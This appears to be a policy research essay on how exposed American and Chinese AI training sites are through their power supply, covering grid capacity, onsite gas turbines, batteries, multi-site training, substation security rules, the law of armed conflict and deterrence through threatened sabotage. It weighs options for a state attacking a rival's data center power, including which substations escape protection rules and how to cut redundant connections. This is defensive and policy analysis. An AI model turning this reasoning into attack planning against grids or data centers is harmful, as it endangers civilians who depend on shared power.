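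Fortune (2025) quotes Ma's impression from a tour of Chinese AI centers that "people treated energy availability as a given." Ma knows the industry, but the hosts of such a tour are unlikely to show visitors their worst shortages. OpenAI also has an interest in persuading the government to support more power plants. Wind and solar make up most of the capacity in both countries' totals, so neither comparison measures how much steady power a data center could get.

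*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, an essay by Anson Ho and three colleagues that Epoch AI published in December 2025, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky likewise expects that American supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. Demand for electricity barely grew for decades until recently, so the slow growth in national generation over that period is poor evidence that the country cannot build more.

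The argument is mainly about cost. According to Works in Progress, the Stargate campus in Abilene will cost well over $40 billion and is expected to draw 1.2 GW at peak. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the campus at full power would cost about $840 million a year, roughly a tenth as much. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly total would rise by less than 10 percent. A company that can afford the chips can therefore outbid most other customers for power, or pay for expensive sources that a steel mill could not afford.

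Flexible demand could also let data centers use grid capacity that already exists. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new data centers if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual use by 0.25 percent. This equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The grid has plenty of unused capacity in most other hours because utilities build it for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

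Chips appear to limit China more than electricity does. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, although it has changed the rules several times. As of May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), despite generating less than half as much electricity as China. The largest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

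China's chip shortage also offsets part of its advantage in power. Ma notes that Chinese AI infrastructure relies heavily on domestic chips, which generally do less computing per unit of electricity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needed about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as NVIDIA's comparable GB200 system. At that ratio, a gigawatt in China would support less than half as much AI work as one in the United States. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), a University of Washington blog post, describes the United States as constrained by a shortage of power and China by a shortage of chips.

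The evidence so far supports Epoch AI's view of the race as a whole. American companies have continued to build the largest sites in the world despite the queues, and China's surplus of electricity has not given it more computing. This could change if China learns to make enough good chips, since it could then use its surplus to run them while American developers were still waiting for power.

But power is easier to buy with several years' notice than after an accident or attack. An owner who can pay any price for electricity may still have to wait for a turbine, a transformer or a connection study. The United States could therefore have enough power for its AI industry by 2030 and still be unable to supply one damaged site with a new gigawatt within six months.

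### From national totals to a single site

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. Replacement power can run into the same problem. A plant 500 miles away may have a gigawatt to spare, but the lines in between may already be full. Grid operators call this congestion, and they often run an expensive plant near the customers while a cheaper one farther away is idle.

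National totals don't show how quickly a training site could recover from a power failure. That depends on how many grid connections the site has, whether they share a substation upstream, and how much of the load each can carry. It also depends on whether the contract guarantees power at all times or lets the utility interrupt it, and on what else the surrounding grid has to supply on a hot afternoon with one line out of service.

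A region's spare power doesn't determine how vulnerable a particular data center is. A Chinese site could rely on a single vulnerable supply even in a province with gigawatts to spare, while a site in northern Virginia, where the grid is crowded, could have two independent connections, each able to run it alone. The utility and the site's owner usually know how the site is supplied, but they seldom publish this, partly for security reasons.

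## Onsite power, dispersed training and other defenses

Owners of training sites can do little about the region's spare power, but they can choose how their sites are supplied. They can build power plants next to the data halls, install batteries, pay for a second grid connection or spread a training run over several sites. Regulators can also make utilities protect important substations. Most of these measures replace some dependence on the grid with dependence on something else.

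### Onsite generation

More than a quarter of the data center capacity planned in the United States includes onsite generation. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 such projects with a combined capacity of about 90 GW as of mid-2026. Thomas heads Cleanview, a company that tracks power and data center projects, and checked permits and company filings against satellite images. An earlier edition put the share at 30 percent, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*.

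Few of these power plants exist yet. Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, and 60 percent of the planned capacity had only been announced or was in early planning. Thomas expects American capacity to reach 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a similar gap worldwide, with 2 GW of onsite gas power operating in March and about 114 GW planned.

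| Data center | Onsite generation, mid-2026 | Role of the public grid |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee and Mississippi | 1,498 MW of gas turbines running | The first site opened on mobile generators without waiting for a full connection |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 360 MW running, about 1 GW planned | Supplies the rest; the turbines may become backup once the connection is complete |
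| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW under construction | None |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | 366 MW planned | None for the first five years, then possibly a connection |

The turbines at Abilene supplement the grid, since their 360 MW would cover less than a third of the campus's peak demand. Colossus comes closer to independence from the grid. Colossus 2 probably needs between 1,135 and 1,324 MW at peak, including cooling and other overheads. The 1,498 MW of turbines could carry that load, but would leave only 174 to 363 MW to power Colossus 1 and cover for turbines under repair.

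A data center needs more than generating capacity to run without the grid. Generators connected to a public grid normally follow its frequency and voltage. If the grid fails, the site has to disconnect and control both itself, while its computers' demand rises and falls sharply within seconds. It also needs a way to restart its generators without outside power. A planned campus in Utah with no utility connection would have 1.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries that can set the frequency, and engines that can start unaided. A site that only supplements its grid supply may lack such equipment, in which case its generators could stop when the grid does.

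Most developers chose onsite generation because it was faster than waiting for a grid connection. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so waiting costs far more than running an inefficient power plant. Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) also attributes the trend to grids that cannot meet demand within five years. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* warns that new energy infrastructure could take a decade, which applies better to large plants and transmission lines than to the small machines most developers are buying.

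Almost all of these machines burn natural gas, which arrives by pipeline. A gigawatt of small turbines would use about 230 billion British thermal units (Btu) of gas a day, at a typical 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. One pipeline project in FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) would carry about 1.2 trillion Btu a day, enough for five sites of that size. A day's gas for one site would fill about 220 million cubic feet at normal pressure, so storing much of it at the data center is impractical.

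Gas supply also depends partly on electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts shut down some of the equipment that produced and moved gas, which left power plants short of fuel and made the power cuts worse. A regional blackout could therefore reduce the gas supply to a training site that has no grid connection. However, crews can usually replace a damaged section of pipe within days or weeks, much sooner than a factory can build a large transformer.

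A pipeline can also be blocked. New Mexico blocked one that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant at Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus. Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date.

Most developers of onsite power have avoided depending on a few large machines, partly because the largest turbines are hard to get. Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use them. If one unit broke down, a site with twenty 20 MW units would lose 5 percent of its power, while a site with a single 400 MW turbine would lose all of it. Small units are also quicker to replace. GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW mobile turbines in 14 days, but the owner would first have to find one for sale. Five manufacturers account for 94 percent of the equipment that Thomas identified.

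Generators beside the data halls can feed the site's own network directly, which may avoid the need for the largest transformers. But this puts the power supply and the computers in the same place, where one attack could damage both. Anti-AI groups have already attacked generators and other power equipment outside data centers, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

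The safest arrangement would be onsite generation plus a grid connection, each able to run the whole site. An attacker would have to interrupt the gas supply and the grid power at the same time. Many developers may end up with something like this anyway, since they plan to generate their own power now, connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup.

### Batteries

Batteries at a gigawatt site last minutes or hours. Meta's planned power plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes 176 battery containers that together deliver 339 MW and hold 678 MWh, enough for two hours at full output. The table shows how many of these containers a gigawatt site would need to get through longer outages.

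| Outage | Energy needed for 1 GW | Battery containers |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 2 GWh | About 520 |
| One day | 24 GWh | About 6,200 |
| Four and a half days, as in Berlin | 108 GWh | About 28,000 |
| Six months | 4,380 GWh | About 1.1 million |

If all the grid batteries that the United States added in 2025 could run for two hours at full power, together they could supply a one-gigawatt data center for 30 hours. Batteries therefore protect well against voltage dips and short outages, but they are almost useless against the loss of a transformer that takes a year to replace.

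Operators mostly buy large batteries for reasons other than defense. A report described by S&P Global lists five uses for them at data centers, including smoothing the rapid power swings of AI training and reducing the need for diesel backup. Batteries respond within milliseconds, faster than any gas engine. Colossus had 324 MW of batteries by May 2025, and Thomas estimates that its owner is aiming for about 1 GW. A site that relies on batteries to keep its own generators stable is also exposed to the supply and software risks of equipment with Chinese parts.

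### A second grid connection

A second connection costs little compared with the computers it protects. The planned Alaska transmission line comes to about $1.9 million a mile, and a line for a gigawatt site in a populated area could cost several times as much. At $5 million a mile, 20 miles of line would cost $100 million, plus the substation equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site cost $24.1 billion, so the line alone would add about 0.4 percent.

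A second grid connection can fully replace the first only if the utility keeps a gigawatt free on the other route, which is hard in crowded regions where other customers are waiting for that power. An owner could accept a smaller second connection and run only part of the site during an outage. Owners seldom publish these arrangements, so it is hard to know how common full second connections are.

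A site with two grid connections can also lose both at once. Their lines may meet at the same upstream substation or share part of their route. In a regional shortage, the grid operator may order the site to cut its demand however many lines it has. A voltage dip can reach both connections at once, so a second line might not have helped many of the data centers that dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2026. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM was considering ride-through standards after that incident. Such standards would do more against dips than another connection to the same grid.

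### Training across several sites

A developer can also spread one training run over distant sites, usually by keeping a complete copy of the model at each site and training each copy on different data. The sites then exchange the changes to the model's internal numbers and average them, so that every copy is the same again. The much heavier traffic between chips working on the same copy stays inside each site.

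The cost of these exchanges depends on the size of the model, the speed of the link and how often the sites use it:

share of time spent waiting = exchange time ÷ (exchange time + computing time between exchanges)

Suppose two sites train a model the size of Llama 3, or 810 gigabytes. Sending that much data at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second takes about 6.5 seconds. If the sites exchange their changes after every ten seconds of computing and wait for each exchange to finish, they spend 39 percent of their time waiting. A link ten times as fast would reduce this to 6 percent. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in optical fiber covers 700 miles in about six thousandths of a second.

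Exchanging changes less often saves even more time. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites trained for 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, each exchange would take only 0.13 percent of the time, even over the slower link. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the link never has to carry everything at once. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from the same data. Published tests have mostly used models far smaller than the leading ones.

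Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and in 2025 it said the same of Gemini 2.5. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job."

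Data centers can work on the same training job without running a single synchronized computation. Microsoft notes that training now includes several kinds of work, such as fine-tuning a model after the main run and producing artificial data for it to learn from. Microsoft's network can assign these to different sites. These statements are therefore good evidence that distant sites can work on the same model, but weaker evidence that they can share the main run without losing much speed.

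Google's experience shows that training no longer requires all the computing to be in one place, contrary to what Thomas writes, although a single site is simpler to run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over about two dozen sites. That was a feasibility study, and nobody is known to have tried a run of that size.

To stop a dispersed run completely, an attacker would have to cut at least one power supply per site, and more where sites have their own generators or a second connection. Microsoft's two sites have at least two supplies between them. The table assumes a 100-day run on equal sites, one of which permanently loses power on day 50 while the others keep running.

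| Number of sites | Computing power left | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | When the power returns or the developer finds another site |
| 2 | 50% | Day 150 |
| 4 | 75% | Day 117 |
| 10 | 90% | Day 106 |

An attacker would have to disable eight of the ten sites on day 50 to delay the last of these runs by six months. But real sites differ in size, and losing the largest would cause a longer delay than the table shows.

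Dispersing training across sites helps only if the training software can drop a site and continue. If every site has to take part in every step, adding sites makes interruptions more frequent. Ten sites that each lose power once every 100 days would interrupt the run about once every 10 days.

Dispersed training also makes the developer depend on long fiber links. Damage to a link would stop data exchange over it, but traffic can often take another route, and crews can usually repair fiber within hours or days. Meanwhile, each site can keep training alone for a time if the training method allows it.

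A developer that hasn't linked several sites beforehand may struggle to move a training run after an attack. The American Security Project puts overall data center availability at 1 percent, apparently meaning the share of space that is vacant, and little of that would suit a large training cluster. Companies that already own several large sites are therefore best able to recover.

### The physical security standard for substations

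The main American rule on protecting substations from physical attack is a NERC standard called CIP-014. FERC approved the first version in November 2014, the year after the Metcalf attack, and approved the latest one, CIP-014-4, on September 10, 2026. The new version takes effect on October 1, 2028, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

The standard is meant to keep an attack on one substation from bringing down a large part of the grid. A June 2025 draft, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), sets out how owners identify the substations that matter:

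1. The owner lists every substation with equipment at 500,000 volts or more. It adds those between 200,000 and 499,000 volts that connect to at least three other substations and score more than 3,000 points. A line of 200,000 to 299,000 volts counts for 700 points, and a line of 300,000 to 499,000 volts for 1,300. Some substations that are essential to nuclear plants or to the grid's operating limits also go on the list.
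2. The owner simulates the loss of each listed substation. Those whose loss could make the grid unstable, split it apart or cause cascading failures count as critical.
3. An outside expert checks the results. For each critical substation, the owner then assesses the threats, writes a security plan and has another outsider review it.

A substation that mainly serves a data center would rarely qualify as critical. If it had only two 345,000-volt lines, it would score 2,600 and be excluded at the first step. With three such lines to three different substations, it would score 3,900 and go on to the simulation. But losing the substation would mostly remove the data center's own demand, and PJM's grid stayed stable when it lost 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026. The substation would probably count as critical only if much of the surrounding region's power passed through it.

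The draft requires owners to set a limit on acceptable loss of demand. A site of several gigawatts might exceed that limit, especially on a smaller grid such as the one in Texas. The strategic value of the computers is not part of the test. Because the standard applies to transmission companies, a substation owned by an AI company may fall outside it.

The new version makes the simulations stricter but doesn't broaden the criteria for selecting substations. Ontario grid operator IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) says NERC found inconsistencies in how owners did their assessments but still considered the selection criteria appropriate. Owners must now also consider a neighboring substation within 1,500 feet, since one attack could disable both. An attack could likewise cut both of a data center's grid connections if the substations serving them are side by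 side.

After the attacks of late 2022, FERC asked whether every substation on the high-voltage grid should have a minimum level of protection. Ampyx Cyber reports that NERC advised against this in 2023, arguing that a fixed minimum would not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack. NERC preferred to combine security with spare equipment and preparation for repairs. That is a reasonable way to protect the grid as a whole, but it leaves most data center substations for their owners to protect.

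### Proposals for federal protection

The American Security Project wants the federal government to treat the largest AI data centers as critical infrastructure in their own right. The government currently recognizes 16 critical sectors and assigns an agency to each. Data centers fall under several of them, so no single agency has the job of assessing their risks or leading the response to an attack. In June 2026, the American Security Project proposed:

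- a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector for AI data centers, under CISA
- federal minimum standards for their cyber and physical security, and a duty to report serious incidents
- a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for energy, water, communications and data centers

The third proposal, which concerns the grid most directly, would require agencies to map the power and water systems each data center depends on and to hold joint exercises. Such a map could reveal that two supposedly independent connections share a weakness, but the government would have to guard it well because an attacker would find it just as useful.

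The American Security Project also estimates that the country needs at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing capacity by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. It cites a commercial guide to data center prices for the $2 billion figure, so that estimate is rough. As an alternative to a new sector, it suggests a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure. That might help the owner of a damaged site get a replacement transformer sooner.

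Federal action since June has mostly concerned other problems. In July, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a framework for critical infrastructure security. It would replace one that the Trump administration eliminated in 2025, a decision that dismayed experts and infrastructure operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). The new framework could make cooperation easier, but would not by itself add data centers to the list of critical sectors.

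Regulators have moved faster on how data centers behave during grid disturbances. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of large computing loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

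These rules cover voltage and frequency, so they wouldn't require anyone to guard a data center's substation. But registration would bring the owners of gigawatt sites under NERC's authority for the first time, and regulators could later use that authority to set physical security rules.

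## What the two grids imply for a rival's options

A government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI project could refuse to sell it equipment, disrupt its power with a cyberattack, or attack the power supply or the data center with weapons. Its choice would depend on how long each act would delay the project, who else it would harm, whether the victim could find out who was responsible, and how likely the act would be to start a war. The American and Chinese grids differ enough that the same act could have quite different results in the two countries.

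### Five broad options

The table compares the options for a single training site. Entries marked "Inferred" are judgments drawn from the general evidence on outages, repairs and spare capacity. The other entries rest on recorded cases or published assessments.

| Option | Likely delay | Harm to civilians | Ease of attribution | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding equipment | None while the site works; months or more for repairs and new construction | Small and gradual (inferred) | Easy if announced, hard if deliveries merely slow down (inferred) | Low (inferred) |
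| Covert cyber disruption of power | Hours to days | None, or a short blackout | Slow, though investigators have usually named a suspect | Moderate (inferred) |
| Overt cyberattack on power | Hours to days; months if it ruins equipment (inferred) | None, or a short blackout; more if it ruins equipment (inferred) | Easy if the attacker wants to send a message (inferred) | High if the damage is great |
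| Physical attack on the power supply | Days if crews can reroute power or find spares; up to years if they can't | Large on a shared grid, small at a dedicated plant (inferred) | Hard after small attacks, easy after large ones (inferred) | High (inferred) |
| Physical attack on the data center | Six months or more | People at the site and users of its services | Easy for missiles, harder for sabotage | Very high |

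Harris and Harris expect China to use the first option quietly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes their prediction that delivery times for Chinese transformers, generators and other parts will "start to lengthen mysteriously," especially if China thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. The prediction would be hard to test, because waits for transformers had already grown long for ordinary reasons and an American buyer could not easily tell whether China was deliberately delaying an order.

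The United States already withholds equipment from China, but openly, through its restrictions on advanced chips. Each country can therefore withhold something the other is short of without damaging anything. Withholding chips is probably the stronger measure. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay about a quantitative model of attacks on AI infrastructure, argues that buyers can find substitutes for Chinese minerals more easily than for the best chips.

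Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that American and Chinese data centers will mostly be in their own countries, which gives them some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks. A missile fired at one would land in the territory of a nuclear power.

These estimates of delay are for one site, while *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models whole countries. It starts from a forecast of each country's computing power, removes part of it to represent an attack, and compares how soon the country would reach superintelligence with and without the attack. In the model, even destroying 90 percent of a country's existing computing power made little difference to the timing, because new chips soon replaced the old ones.

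Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and doubles its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 units. If chips keep arriving on schedule, another 100 units come within a year and bring the total to 110. That is more than the country had before the attack, but only about half of the 200 it would otherwise have had.

Attacks on chip factories caused a peak delay almost ten times as long in the model, but they worked best years before superintelligence was near. No attack in the last year of development delayed it by more than three years. These results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip supply and software progress, and on the assumption that the victim keeps building as planned, although an attack might frighten off investors and insurers.

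The model does not include attacks on the grid. A power cut that leaves the chips intact should be less damaging than destroying them, because the chips can run again once the electricity returns. But new chips can make up for idle ones only where there is power to run them, and the United States and China differ most in whether they have that power.

### Scarce power and many developers in the United States

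If a gigawatt site in a crowded American region permanently lost its power supply, its owner would have trouble finding another source of power, because reserves are thin and new connections are slow. This is the strongest argument that dependence on the grid is a serious weakness for the owner.

The loss would matter less to the country as a whole, because no company has most of the computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google, which probably has the most, has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, and that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent. If one of them lost its largest site, its American competitors would carry on, and the attack might only change which American company came first.

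The government could also respond to an attack by shifting the country's remaining computers to the leading project. In *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, giving that project nine-tenths of the surviving computing power nearly canceled the delay from a combined attack on the largest data centers and the chip supply. After some weaker attacks, the project ended up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

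As a rough example, suppose a company has 10 percent of the world's computing power, in a country with 75 percent, and an outage idles half of the company's machines. The country still has 70 percent running. If the government took nine-tenths of that for a national project, the project would have 63 percent, over six times what the company had before. In practice, the machines would be scattered over many sites, and taking them from their owners and customers would be legally and politically drastic. But an attacker would have to consider that a successful attack could bring about the national project it feared.

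The value of attacking an American site's power therefore depends on how close the competition is. If one company were far ahead and about to automate AI research at a single site, a six-month outage could change the outcome. If three companies were level, a rival would have to stop all of them and could not pass off the outages as accidents.

Few of the planned onsite power plants are running yet, so most sites still depend on the public grid. Once the plants are built, an attack on the surrounding grid would shut down fewer sites.

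### Spare power and scarce chips in China

China should find it easier to replace lost power because it has more spare generation, builds lines faster and makes its own transformers. These are national advantages, but it is reasonable to infer that a particular Chinese training site shares them if its province has power to spare and the government treats the site as urgent.

Chips would be harder for China to replace than power equipment. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, and assumes that this share will fall to 9 percent as China becomes less able to import American chips, smuggle them in or rent computers that use them abroad. A country in that position would be hurt more by a fire in a data hall than by a failed substation. After a power failure, China could also move intact chips to one of its many new data centers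 that have electricity but few customers.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the three Yandex supercomputers at the data centers that Ukraine struck use NVIDIA's A100 chips, which Russia could not easily replace. If the supercomputers had burned, Russia might have been unable to buy equivalents. China is much better placed because it makes its own AI chips, but it too would lose more from damaged chips than from an outage of the same length.

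Long transmission lines reduce China's advantage, because a failed line may cut data centers off from the spare generation. The remote western hubs avoid that problem, but a remote site may have few alternative routes for a large supply. Cutting it off would also harm fewer neighbors, which gives an attacker less reason for restraint.

China could also become more vulnerable by trying to catch up. Chinese chips are divided among many companies, and the AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1 percent of the world's computing power. In its scenario, China starts to pool its chips in a single national effort. This would help China compete with the American leaders, but if the pooled chips sat on one campus, they would all depend on the same power supply.

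There is much less evidence on Chinese sites than on American ones. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* relies on estimates of chip supply and demand because Epoch AI's data includes so little about Chinese computing power. There is also little public information on how large Chinese sites connect to the grid, how much backup they have, or how long a Chinese utility waits for a large transformer. American developers file permits and answer to investors, so researchers can describe American weaknesses in detail. This could make American sites look more vulnerable by comparison than they are.

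### Homes and hospitals on the same grid

Most large American training sites share at least part of their electricity supply with the public. *When the lights go out* (Giorgou and Zeith, 2023), written by two legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that water pumps, sewage treatment and cold storage for food and medicine need electricity, and that hospitals need both electricity and clean water. When one service fails, others can follow, and repairs may take from hours to years.

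These risks may protect a training site, because a government that wants to delay an AI project without starting a war has good reason to avoid an act that could kill hospital patients. The victim's leaders would be under pressure to respond to the deaths as well as the delay.

The same shared equipment could spread the effects of a limited attack. An attacker who expected to cut off only the training site might misjudge how the rest of the grid would react, which even a utility with full knowledge of its own network can't always predict. If the outage spread across the region, the victim might conclude that a wider war had begun. Shared supply therefore makes an attack less likely but more dangerous if it happens.

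A dedicated plant at a remote site reverses both effects. An attack there would harm few people outside the site, so the victim could treat it as a limited act. But the attacker would also have less to fear. Supporters of MAIM, who want the threat of sabotage to be believable, should prefer this arrangement. A company that mainly wants to avoid an attack might be safer on the public grid, although part of its safety would then come from the harm an attack would do to other people who use the grid.

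Even a dedicated power plant doesn't confine all the harm from an attack to the data center. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI data centers can disrupt other critical infrastructure connected to them. If a site trains models at night and serves hospitals or banks by day, an attack on it would also harm those customers.

### The law of armed conflict

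People often call power systems that serve both soldiers and civilians "dual-use," but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict does not recognize the term. The law classifies an object as either a military objective, which an enemy may attack under certain conditions, or a civilian object, which it may not.

Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, written about the Iran war, sets out a two-part test for whether an object is a military target. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and damaging it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Power plants and substations normally count as civilian, but one that supplies an air defense network or a weapons factory may pass both parts.

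An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as limiting the strike or choosing a different target that would achieve the same military result with less harm.

Lawyers disagree about three points that matter for a training site's power supply.

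For a target to be lawful, Giorgou and Zeith require a close connection with military operations, and they rule out attacks whose only purpose is to weaken an enemy's economy or force it to negotiate. They also reject treating a whole grid as a military objective, because an attacker has to judge each piece of equipment separately. The United States takes the broader view that a power plant can be a lawful target if it helps sustain the enemy's ability to wage war, and Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026) defends that position.

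The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* tells commanders to consider deaths that would come very soon after an attack, such as those at a hospital that loses power, but lets them leave out remote harms. The manual's reasons are that remote harms are hard to predict and that the other side is responsible for protecting its own population. The ICRC wants attackers to count indirect effects as well. This could greatly change the expected death toll, since many of the deaths from a long blackout might come weeks later, from unsafe water and interrupted medical care.

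Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* argues that an attacker, including one using cyber operations, must weigh civilians' loss of a power grid's service as a harm even when the grid is a military objective. Otherwise, an outage that caused no physical damage could be treated as harmless. Lawyers broadly agree that inconvenience does not count as harm, but they disagree on how to treat the loss of a system's function when nobody is hurt and nothing is broken.

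These rules fit awkwardly with MAIM, which aims to stop something that does not yet exist. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center counts as a military objective if armed forces use it or plan to use it to help their operations, and if damaging it would hinder them. A data center does not qualify just because a company once trained a model there that soldiers now use. The case for treating a data center as a military objective would be weak if it hosted a commercial training run that might later have military uses, and much stronger if it hosted a government project to build AI for weapons, particularly under the American view that the military advantage need not be immediate.

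The paper also describes a duty to separate military from civilian computing where practical. South Korea keeps sensitive defense data in a separate data center, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. The same reasoning favors giving a military AI project its own power plant. An attack on that plant would not cut off power to nearby civilians, but the plant would also be much easier to classify as a lawful target than a substation that feeds a city.

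The rules on targets apply once there is an armed conflict, but a peacetime attack raises the question of whether a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter forbids force except in cases such as self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is the real aggression and that sabotaging it can be self-defense. This stretches the ordinary idea of self-defense a long way, since the victim of the sabotage would not have attacked anyone and the saboteur would be acting on a forecast.

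The law has not stopped armies from attacking power systems. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace the growth of American attacks on dual-use objects to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical infrastructure. In April 2026, President Trump threatened to "knock out every single Power Plant" in Iran if it refused a deal, according to Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*. Threatening every plant to win a negotiation conflicts with two of the limits that Giorgou and Zeith describe.

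Lawfire also offers a justification for striking Iran's plants as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. The *Expert Q&A* replies that reprisals are a last resort under strict conditions, which the parties to the Iran war had probably not met. With this much disagreement among lawyers in one country, a rival that wanted to attack a power supply could probably find a legal argument for it. The law is more likely to influence how other governments judge the attack than to prevent it.

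### Short outages as warnings

The case for reversible outages is that they let a government make a threat without doing much damage. Power comes back, the chips survive and nobody has to rebuild anything. Delaney argues that an attacker can show where its limits are by escalating gradually. The attacker would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happened. A brief outage at a training site could be a first step, showing that the attacker could reach the site and was willing to act.

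The case against is that a cheap option may tempt a government to use it too soon. Suppose *v* is the value of a delay if the rival's project really is about to give it dominance, *c* is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Attacking looks worthwhile when:

*p* × *v* > *c*

The attacker therefore needs to be at least *c*/*v* certain. The numbers below are invented, and only the ratios between them matter.

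| Act | Cost (*c*) | Value of the delay (*v*) | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a few hours | 5 | 1 | Never worthwhile for the delay alone |
| Six-month outage that looks deniable | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Open missile strike | 60 | 80 | 75% |

A short outage is hardly tempting as sabotage because it achieves so little, and a government would use it only to send a message. The dangerous case is lasting damage that the attacker believes it can deny causing, because a one-in-five suspicion could then be enough to prompt an attack. The consequences for the attacker might also be much worse than it expected, for example if investigators identified it or the outage spread to a city.

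*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a related timing problem. Physical attacks delay a rival most when they come early, but an early attacker has the least evidence that the rival is dangerous. This problem should be smaller for attacks on power than for attacks on chips. An outage works best during an important training run, when the attacker also has better evidence, so it has more reason to wait.

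But the rival may not be able to wait safely. The essay compares cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to weapons that work once, because each attack exposes a flaw that the defender can then fix. If the rival cuts the power as a warning, it may lose the access it needs to carry out its threat. If it holds back, a software update or a search for intruders may remove the access anyway. A government that has hidden in a utility's network for years could feel pressure to act before it loses access if it hears that the utility is replacing its equipment.

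The victim also has to interpret the outage. If the power failed at a training site during a crisis over Taiwan, the US government might not know whether China was sending a message about AI or beginning an attack on the whole country. Even an outage that China could end in an hour might lead to an irreversible response.

These arguments favor reversible outages only under fairly narrow conditions. The attacker would have to give up deniability by announcing what it had done and why, the outage would have to stay small, and the victim would have to believe that the attacker did not plan to go further.

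### Unequal exposure

MAIM assumes that each side can stop the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that a stable standoff requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. It adds that governments could deliberately increase both.

The two countries need not be vulnerable in the same way to deter each other. China might threaten American power supplies and the United States might threaten Chinese chips, and each might hold back if it feared a long enough delay. Deterrence depends on how long each could delay the other by any means.

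The present balance looks uneven on that measure. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* calls a preemptive Chinese strike on American computing power almost infeasible. China would have to destroy far more targets than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home. If it also attacked the factories that make American chips, it would cut off part of its own supply, and an equal American response would leave it further behind. An attack on power supplies might spare China's chip imports, but it would not avoid the other problems.

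The United States leads in computing power, so it is the country MAIM most needs to deter. Its computing power is also spread over more companies and sites, so a few outages would delay it less. MAIM would not slow the race much if it worked well on the follower but poorly on the leader.

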